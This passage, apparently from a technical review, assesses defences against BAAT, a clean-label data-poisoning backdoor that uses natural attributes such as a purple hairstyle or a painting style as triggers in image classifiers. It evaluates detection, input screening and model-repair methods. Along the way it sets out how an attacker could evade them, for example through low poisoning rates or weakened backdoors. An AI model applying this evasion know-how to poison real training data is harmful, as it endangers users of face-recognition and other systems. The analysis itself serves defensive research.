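SAGE might work quite well against an attribute trigger, because SAGE relies on the poisoned images resembling one another. Two verified photographs of Tom with purple hair would be good references for finding the other 318 if the network's features reflect hair. But a network trained on small pictures of everyday objects may not capture hairstyles, and Han and colleagues caution that SAGE may perform worse on images unlike those in their tests.

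The harder requirement is having confirmed poisons. An expert would have to establish that somebody had edited Tom's hair in photographs that might each pass for genuine. The defender could then simply look for other photographs with the same hair. A tool like SAGE adds more when the trigger is invisible, because a person can't see from a confirmed poison what to look for.

### Counting attributes class by class

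People can name an attribute trigger, so a program could check for one more directly. It could record which attributes appear in each training image and compare how common they are in different classes. In the face experiment, it would find the purple hi-top in 320 of Tom's 400 photographs and in none or almost none of the other 7,600. No one seems to have published a test of this against BAAT, so what follows is reasoning about how it would work.

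The attacker can't easily avoid the check by choosing a common attribute, because BAAT needs a value that is rare in the other classes, and this rarity makes it stand out in a count.

Low poisoning rates are a bigger obstacle, because any program that recognises attributes makes mistakes. Let $t$ be the share of images with the attribute that the program recognises, and $f$ the share of other images in which it wrongly reports the attribute. If $q$ is the poisoned share of a class of $n$ images, and the attribute is otherwise absent, the excess in that class, measured in standard errors, is about

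$$\frac{q\,(t - f)}{\sqrt{f(1-f)/n}} .$$

The table applies this to the tests of BAAT against a ResNet-18, for a program with $t = 90\%$ and $f = 1\%$. The face experiment is from Zhu and colleagues, and the others are from Yang and colleagues.

| Test | Poisoned share of class | Images in class | Excess in standard errors | BAAT's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 80% | 400 | 143 | 80.60% |
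| ImageNet | 40% | 1,300 | 129 | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 500 | 20 | 83.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 5,000 | 2.5 | 34.99% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 0.04% | about 50,000 | 0.8 | 37.01% |

In the three tests where BAAT succeeded most of the time, the attribute would be obvious. On CIFAR-10, the signal is too weak to be useful, because a defender who checks 100 attributes in ten classes makes 1,000 comparisons, and about six of them would exceed 2.5 standard errors by chance. On CelebA-8, the 20 poisoned photographs would be hard to find among about 500 false reports. The check would therefore force the attacker to use low poisoning rates, at which BAAT has so far worked much less well.

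In real data, the program makes different mistakes in different classes and innocent classes differ in their attributes, but the calculation assumes that neither happens. Pictures of ships usually contain water, and pictures of snowploughs contain snow. Face datasets are especially difficult because people differ in the same attributes that an attacker would use. One person may wear glasses in nearly every photograph, and another may be the only one with a shaved head. The count would flag both, as well as a man who really has purple hair. It can produce a shortlist for a person to examine, but it can't prove that anyone has tampered with the data.

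The defender also needs to know which attributes to count. A fixed list might include black, brown, blond and grey hair but not purple. The attacker could also combine two fairly common attributes, such as a red scarf and round glasses, so that only the combination is rare. A list of 100 attributes has 4,950 possible pairs, and checking all of them would produce many more false alarms.

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, could remove the need for a fixed list. The defender could have it describe the hair, clothing, background and style of every picture in free text, and then count the descriptions. The model can describe a hairstyle that nobody had thought to list. But it might leave out a feature that seems unimportant, and it may use different words for the same thing in different pictures.

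### Asking vision-language models to find the trigger

*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) uses vision-language models more directly. Its system, TrueBiometric, protects face-recognition models against triggers such as make-up, hats and glasses. Five vision-language models check each training image for a possible trigger, and the system flags the image if at least three find one. The defender doesn't need verified clean images or any knowledge of what the trigger looks like.

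Voting helps if the models make different mistakes. If each model were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right 99.1% of the time, which would still leave about 70 errors in 8,000 photographs. The gain would be smaller if the models tended to misjudge the same images, as they might with a convincing hairstyle.

Wahida and colleagues report that TrueBiometric detected and corrected poisoned images with 100% accuracy on three face datasets, without reducing accuracy on clean images. It is unclear how far this result applies to clean-label attacks. They say their attacker leaves the correct labels in place, but in their main illustration somebody applies make-up to photographs of one man and labels them as another. This is a dirty-label attack, which a defence could detect from the wrong name alone.

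BAAT would be a harder test because the system checks each image separately. A single photograph of Tom with purple hair may contain nothing suspicious, and the system can't detect that the same rare hairstyle keeps appearing under one name. If the models flagged every unusual hairstyle, they would catch the edited photographs but also flag many people who dye their hair.

The correction step is also a poor match for BAAT. TrueBiometric adds a small amount of noise to a flagged image rather than deleting it, and calculates the noise so that the classifier gives the right answer. But a backdoored classifier already gives the right answer for an edited photograph of Tom, so the noise has no error to correct. The noise would also be too small to change the colour of purple hair. Deleting the flagged photographs would be safer, although the classifier would then have only 80 photographs of Tom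 to learn from.

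## Defences that test inputs, reconstruct triggers or repair the model

After training a model on poisoned images, a victim can still search it for a backdoor, screen or alter its inputs, or change its parameters to try to remove the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues tested ten such defences against BAAT, all with a ResNet-18 and the triggers from the main experiments, a purple hi-top hairstyle on faces and an oil-painting style on ImageNet.

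### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse takes each class $t$ in turn and looks for the smallest fixed pattern that makes the model assign pictures of other classes to it. It searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \|m\| .$$

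The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. A large pattern is needed to make a clean model label every picture "Tom", but a small square is enough if the model has a BadNets backdoor. Neural Cleanse therefore flags a class whose mask is much smaller than those of the other classes.

Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the BadNets trigger that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison. That trigger suits its search because it was a white square of 12 by 12 pixels, less than 1% of the picture. For BAAT, Neural Cleanse produced shapeless patterns, and on faces these were not concentrated on the hair.

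A defence can detect a backdoor without recovering the trigger. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is unusually small, but Zhu and colleagues show only pictures of the patterns. The method would have correctly flagged "Tom" if that mask was small enough, even though the pattern looked meaningless. Their test shows that a defender couldn't use Neural Cleanse to identify the trigger, but it doesn't show whether the method would have detected the backdoor.

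SentiNet looks for the trigger in individual pictures. It uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a prediction, and checks whether a highlighted region behaves abnormally. It assumes that the trigger occupies a small, separate part of the picture. On BadNets images, the heat maps picked out the white square. On BAAT images, they covered the outline of the object or nearly the whole picture, so there was no suspicious region to cut out.

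This is expected for a painting style, since the trigger is everywhere in the image. It is more surprising for hair, but the heat maps may be too coarse. The last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-18 divides a picture of 128 by 128 pixels into a grid of only 4 by 4 cells. A white square can fit inside one cell, whereas hair shares its cells with the forehead and the background. Zhu and colleagues again show examples but give no detection rate.

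### Screening inputs

STRIP, which lays other pictures over an incoming one, judges the resulting predictions by their entropy. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, the entropy of a prediction is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k ,$$

which is zero when the model is certain and largest when it considers all classes equally likely. STRIP flags inputs whose entropy is lower than that of ordinary pictures.

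SCALE-UP multiplies all of an image's pixel values by several factors and counts how often the prediction stays the same. It relies on the observation that predictions for triggered images tend to change less often under this scaling than predictions for clean ones. Its results are given as AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

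| Test | Faces, BadNets | Faces, BAAT | ImageNet, BadNets | ImageNet, BAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, average entropy | 0.220 | 0.814 | 0.446 | 1.039 |
| SCALE-UP, AUROC | 0.853 | 0.472 | 0.936 | 0.310 |

BAAT is harder for STRIP to detect than BadNets, because its entropy is two to four times as high. Zhu and colleagues conclude that STRIP can hardly detect BAAT, but they don't report the entropy of clean inputs, which is needed to support that conclusion. With natural logarithms, BAAT's entropy of 0.814 is equivalent to predictions spread evenly over about 2.3 classes. If clean faces with other faces laid over them produced predictions spread evenly over six or seven of the 20 people, BAAT's images would still stand out, but if the spread were only two people, STRIP would be useless.

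The SCALE-UP results do include clean images. On faces, the AUROC of 0.472 is close to chance. On ImageNet, 0.310 is well below chance, so the repainted pictures were usually less stable than ordinary ones. A defender who reversed the rule and flagged unstable pictures would have an AUROC of 0.690.

The reversed rule would still be a poor detector. If the scores of clean and triggered images follow bell curves of equal width, a defender who accepts false alarms on 5% of clean images would catch about 17% of the repainted ones, compared with 69% for a detector with the AUROC of 0.936 that SCALE-UP achieved against BadNets. The reversed rule would also miss nearly all BadNets images, and the defender doesn't know in advance which attack to expect. Flagging both very high and very low scores would cover both attacks but raise more false alarms. Predictions on oil paintings may also be unstable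 in a model with no backdoor, in which case the reversed rule would detect paintings and provide no evidence of an attack.

### Altering inputs before classification

A defender can also alter every picture slightly to try to break the trigger, rather than rejecting suspicious pictures. An auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, tends to remove faint noise. Zhu and colleagues used one already trained on ImageNet. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture, here by 12 pixels, and fills the space with a border, so that a trigger no longer appears where it was during training. The table gives benign accuracy followed by attack success rate.

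| Images | No defence | Auto-encoder | ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 77.15% / 80.60% | 73.85% / 68.55% | 67.60% / 35.65% |
| ImageNet | 82.46% / 59.28% | 64.74% / 47.20% | 73.88% / 37.62% |

The auto-encoder gave little protection. On ImageNet, it reduced both accuracy and attack success by about a fifth, so it damaged the images without specifically affecting the trigger. Zhu and colleagues explain that it works against small added noise, which does not describe triggers such as a hairstyle or a painting style.

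The face result also suggests that the model responds mainly to something coarser than faint traces of the editing program, such as the hairstyle itself. An auto-encoder should destroy most faint traces, yet the attack kept 85% of its success. However, editing could leave coarse traces too.

ShrinkPad was more effective. On faces, it cut the attack's success rate by more than half, while accuracy fell by about an eighth. Zhu and colleagues call BAAT resistant to it "to a large extent" because the triggers are large and have no fixed position. But purple hair usually appears near the top of a portrait, and a model trained on full-size portraits may rely on that position. Losing nine or ten percentage points of accuracy would be too much for most users. The defender could try to regain the accuracy by training on shrunken pictures too, but if the poisoned pictures were also shrunk, the model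 would learn to recognise the trigger in that form.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) describes TRIM, a more selective method that needs only the model's predictions. A segmentation program divides the picture into regions, and TRIM skips any that cover more than a quarter of it, since these are probably the main object or the background. It fills in each remaining region in turn with plausible content and runs the model on the result. If the prediction changes, TRIM treats the region as a possible trigger. It then fills in all such regions at once and uses the prediction for the cleaned picture.

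The test most relevant to BAAT used VSSC, the attack that inserts objects suited to the image, such as flowers. On a ten-class ImageNet set, TRIM cut VSSC's success rate from 91.61% to 5.13%, while benign accuracy fell from 84.17% to 78.73%. In the same test, ShrinkPad left a success rate of 58.90% and lowered benign accuracy to 68.50%. TRIM did less well against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, cutting the attack's success rate from 98.12% to 16.34%.

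Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test BAAT. TRIM can't find a painting style used as a trigger, because the style fills the picture and TRIM never removes a region that large. It is more likely to work on hair, which often covers less than a quarter of a photograph. If the filling program replaced a purple hi-top with ordinary hair, the model might recognise Tina again. But the program might also draw purple hair, and a new hairstyle could change the prediction for somebody whose photograph contains no trigger. The method is also slow, because the high-quality version takes about six seconds to fill in one region.

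### Repairing the model

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on clean images to try to remove the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on half of the clean training images. On faces, the attack success rate stayed above 70% throughout.

None of the clean photographs shows a purple hi-top, so the link between that hairstyle and Tom causes no errors for retraining to correct. The retraining was also limited, because Zhu and colleagues updated only the fully connected layers at the end of the network and left the feature-extraction layers unchanged. A defender with a verified half of the training set hardly needs to repair the model anyway, because 4,000 clean face photographs would be enough to train a new, though somewhat less accurate, one.

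Fine-pruning, as Xiang and colleagues describe it, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, on the assumption that only the backdoor uses them. Zhu and colleagues used 10% of the clean images to prune up to 98% of the channels (groups of neurons that detect the same feature) in the last convolutional layer. This greatly reduced BAAT's success rate, but it also greatly reduced benign accuracy, probably because the trigger shares its channels with ordinary recognition. A face model has to detect hair anyway, so it may have no separate neurons for the purple hi-top.

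Mode connectivity repair (MCR) makes use of a curious property of neural networks. Two trained networks with the same structure can often be joined by a curve through the space of possible parameters, with every network along the curve about as accurate as those at the ends. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two networks, a common choice of curve is

$$\theta(s) = (1-s)^2\,\theta_1 + 2s(1-s)\,\theta_m + s^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1 .$$

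The defender trains only $\theta_m$, the point that bends the curve, on clean images. Networks partway along the curve are then accurate on clean images but may have lost the backdoor, because this training does nothing to preserve it. Zhu and colleagues used the backdoored model and its fine-tuned version as the endpoints, trained the curve for 100 epochs on 10% of the clean images, and selected the network at $s = 0.2$. With this type of curve, that network is a mixture of 64% $\theta_1$, 32% $\theta_m$ and 4% $\theta_2$.

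Neural attention distillation (NAD) starts by fine-tuning a copy of the model, which serves as a teacher. It then trains the backdoored model on clean images to give correct answers and to respond to the same parts of each picture as the teacher. If $A_l$ is a map of how strongly layer $l$ responds at each position, scaled to a length of one, the defender minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta \sum_l \big\| A_l^{\text{teacher}}(x) - A_l^{\text{student}}(x) \big\| .$$

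Zhu and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 1. The table again gives benign accuracy followed by attack success rate.

| Images | No repair | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 77.15% / 80.60% | 77.65% / 17.60% | 74.40% / 76.25% |
| ImageNet | 82.46% / 59.28% | 82.06% / 43.08% | 68.16% / 14.38% |

The most successful defence in the paper was MCR on faces, which removed more than three quarters of the attack's success while benign accuracy rose by half a point. On ImageNet, MCR also preserved accuracy but removed only about a quarter of the attack's success.

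NAD, by contrast, hardly affected the face backdoor, perhaps because fine-tuning had left the backdoor in the teacher as well. On ImageNet, it reduced the attack's success rate to 14.38% but also lowered accuracy by more than 14 points. Such a large loss suggests that the settings were poorly suited to the task. Zhu and colleagues report one value of $\beta$ for NAD and one value of $s$ for MCR, so other settings might give a better compromise.

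*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025) presents a newer repair method, developed partly to counter natural triggers. It gives tattoos, sunglasses and hats as examples of such triggers on faces. The paper also presents a natural-trigger attack on face classification and reports the first successful defence against it. A painting style would be a different kind of test because it changes the whole picture.

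### Is BAAT resistant "to a large extent"?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that BAAT resists existing defences "to a large extent" and write that nobody has yet developed an effective one. Their results support this better for ImageNet than for faces. They tested the auto-encoder, ShrinkPad, MCR and NAD on both datasets, and the attack's success rate stayed above 35% in six of the eight tests. It fell below 20%, the level under which they count an attack as failed, for MCR on faces and NAD on ImageNet.

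Zhu and colleagues judge these two results more leniently than those of the rival attacks. They describe a success rate above 15% after a defence as relatively high, and note that NAD on ImageNet still leaves a rate above 10%. By the 20% standard they apply to the rival attacks, MCR defeated BAAT on faces without reducing accuracy. NAD's result is much less useful to a defender, who would probably reject a model that had lost 14 points of accuracy.

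A defender can measure benign accuracy but not the success rate of an unknown trigger. A defender who tried both repairs and kept the more accurate model would therefore choose MCR on both datasets. The attack would then succeed 17.60% of the time on faces and 43.08% on ImageNet.

A rate of 17.60%, or 352 of the 2,000 edited test photographs, doesn't mean that the backdoor has gone. Even if 100 of those 352 were pictures of Tom himself, the model would have classified 13% of the photographs of other people as Tom, compared with about 5% if its predictions were spread evenly. An attacker who submitted ten edited photographs, each with an independent 17.60% chance of success, would succeed at least once 86% of the time. With a 5% chance per photograph, the figure would be 40%. Both figures would probably be lower in practice because photographs of the same person are not independent, but a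 system's safety still depends heavily on limiting the number of attempts.

It is also hard to tell how much of BAAT's resistance comes from using an attribute. The repair and preprocessing tests include no other attack for comparison, so readers can't check whether the same settings would have removed an ordinary backdoor. Backdoors with quite different triggers can be just as hard to remove. Yang and colleagues tried 19 defences on Checkerboard, whose trigger is a faint fixed pattern, and none consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy.

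### Detectors that expect a strong backdoor

BAAT's moderate success rate could have helped it escape detection. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) argue that researchers have designed and tested most detectors against attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time. They planted ordinary backdoors, then weakened them by training the models further on correctly labelled triggered images until only a small share of triggered images still activated the backdoor.

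Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two newer methods, FreeEagle and DeBackdoor, detected the original backdoors but missed the weakened ones. FreeEagle looks for an unusual bias towards one class inside the network, with an alarm threshold of 1. A CIFAR-10 model scored 2.511 before the backdoor was weakened and 0.219 afterwards. DeBackdoor searches for a trigger that works as often as possible. Its best triggers on CIFAR-10 scored 0.91 for the original backdoor, 0.16 for the weakened one and 0.11 for a clean model. DeBackdoor also missed weakened versions of WaNet, so the problem isn't limited to triggers with fixed patterns.

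BAAT's success rates of 59% and 81% lie between these extremes. When the backdoor fails to activate, the picture gives STRIP or SCALE-UP nothing to detect. Suppose that SCALE-UP's test on ImageNet included every repainted picture, that SCALE-UP ranked all the successful ones above every clean picture, and that the failed ones looked like clean pictures. Its AUROC would then be

$$0.5928 \times 1 + 0.4072 \times 0.5 \approx 0.80 ,$$

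still well below the 0.936 for BadNets. This can't explain the actual result of 0.310, but it shows that comparing BAAT with a stronger attack exaggerates the advantage of an attribute trigger. A fairer test would weaken BadNets until it succeeded as often as BAAT. Zhu and colleagues don't give the success rates of the BadNets models they used for comparison.

A weak backdoor is most useful to an attacker who can test which pictures activate it. Riaz and Yu assume that the attacker supplied the model and kept a copy for such tests. BAAT's attacker supplies only data and has no copy. Poisoning fewer images would also weaken the backdoor and might hide it from detectors, but this attacker would have to guess which edited photographs will work.

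### Detectors that don't look for a fixed pattern

Some newer detectors make weaker assumptions about the trigger. MMBD, published in 2024, constructs an artificial input for each class that makes the model score that class above all others by the widest possible margin. A backdoored class often has an unusually wide margin because the model has learned to respond strongly to the trigger. But a class with distinctive natural features can also have a wide margin, which may cause a false alarm or hide the backdoored class.

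Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, address this by suppressing each class's natural features during the search. If $g_k(z)$ is the model's score for class $k$ on the artificial input $z$, their version of MMBD minimises

$$-\Big[g_t(z) - \max_{k \ne t} g_k(z)\Big] + \lambda\, C_t(z),$$

where $C_t(z)$ measures how closely the internal features of $z$ resemble those of clean images of class $t$. An innocent class has little left once the search avoids its natural features. A backdoored class still has the trigger. The method, called CSO, needs about ten clean images per class and also works with other detectors, including Neural Cleanse.

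The table gives results on CIFAR-10. For each attack, Yang, Miller and Kesidis trained ten backdoored models and ran each detector five times on each model. They counted a detection only if the detector also identified the right target class. The last row gives the share of runs on clean models that raised no alarm.

| Attack | MMBD | MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 30% | 76% |
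| Narcissus | 16% | 56% |
| Refool | 76% | 94% |
| SIG | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet, labels changed | 90% | 88% |
| Input-aware, labels changed | 76% | 84% |
| No backdoor | 86% | 96% |

The gains on the label-consistent attack and Narcissus are large, though they were measured on only ten models each. The results for WaNet and the input-aware attack show that the method can detect sample-specific triggers. Adding CSO to Neural Cleanse helped much less when the poisoned images were correctly labelled, raising its detection rate for the label-consistent attack from 0% to 4%.

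Yang, Miller and Kesidis's method, CSO, could in principle detect an attribute trigger, though they did not test one. It searches for features that make the model predict "Tom" but do not resemble Tom, and purple hair would be such a feature if the clean images show him with his normal hair. The defender has to collect those images independently, because about eight of ten photographs drawn at random from Tom's class in the poisoned training set would show purple hair. With those photographs, CSO would treat purple hair as one of Tom's natural features and suppress it instead of detecting it. The method tolerated wrong labels on up to 30% of the clean images, but that experiment did not test clean images that contain the trigger.

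A defender can also avoid assumptions about the trigger by comparing the suspicious model with models known to be clean. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that pays a company to train a model on a given dataset and wants to know whether the company added a backdoor. The trigger in their tests is a category of unrelated pictures that the company adds to one class, so there is no pattern to reconstruct.

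Berta and colleagues tested the detectors on 14 clean and 14 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, so guessing would classify 14 of the 28 correctly on average. K-Arm, which searches for small triggers much as Neural Cleanse does, classified 19 correctly, and the best adaptation of SCALE-UP classified 20. SODA, which was designed for natural triggers, classified only 15 correctly, and DFTND, another trigger search, classified every model as clean. Berta and colleagues also trained their own reference models and measured how much the suspicious model's outputs differed from those of the clean reference models. This method classified 26 models correctly, and all 28 when the reference models were also trained to be robust to adversarial perturbations.

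These results add to the evidence that detectors built to find trigger patterns do badly when the trigger has no pattern. But the comparison method requires the clean dataset and the exact training procedure. A victim of BAAT has only the poisoned dataset, and anyone who had the clean one could train on it instead.

### Trying out hats, glasses and hairstyles

When the trigger is something people can wear, a defender can test likely objects. For *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) collected pictures of 50 accessories, including sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and fake moustaches. Like Neural Cleanse, their method first computes a pattern that makes the model choose a given person, but it adds a term that favours smooth shapes. It then finds the place and size at which each accessory best matches the pattern, pastes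 the accessory onto clean photographs and counts how many the model assigns to that person.

Raj and colleagues trained 50 face models, each with a different accessory as its trigger, and searched for the triggers using similar but not identical accessories. For 74% of the models, the five best candidates included one of the right type and colour. The figure fell to 56% when they tried the accessories at many positions without the computed pattern as a guide. For triggers that combined two accessories, the figures were 20% with the pattern and 0% without it.

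Finding the trigger in a backdoored model is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. When Raj and colleagues flagged every model that any accessory could fool more than 80% of the time, they caught 94% of the backdoored models but also flagged half of the clean ones. They interpret these false alarms as unintended backdoors. A clean model may well associate a particular pair of glasses with the one person who wears them, but with so many false alarms, the detector can't show that anyone has tampered with the data.

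The method would need changes to find BAAT's trigger, because its first step looks for one pattern to add to every photograph. Neural Cleanse searched the same way and found nothing resembling hair. The defender could skip that step and use a hair editor to try whole hairstyles. Trying 40 cuts in ten colours on 50 clean photographs would require 20,000 edits, which would take about 19 minutes at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for repainting photographs. Their face model would classify about 80% of the pictures with a purple hi-top as Tom, which should stand out if the errors for other hairstyles are spread over many people.

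No one seems to have published such a test. It would work only if the list contained the attacker's hairstyle or one close enough to activate the backdoor, and painting styles are much harder to list. A defender who used a different editor would also miss the backdoor if the model responds to traces HairCLIP leaves in the image and not to the hair itself.
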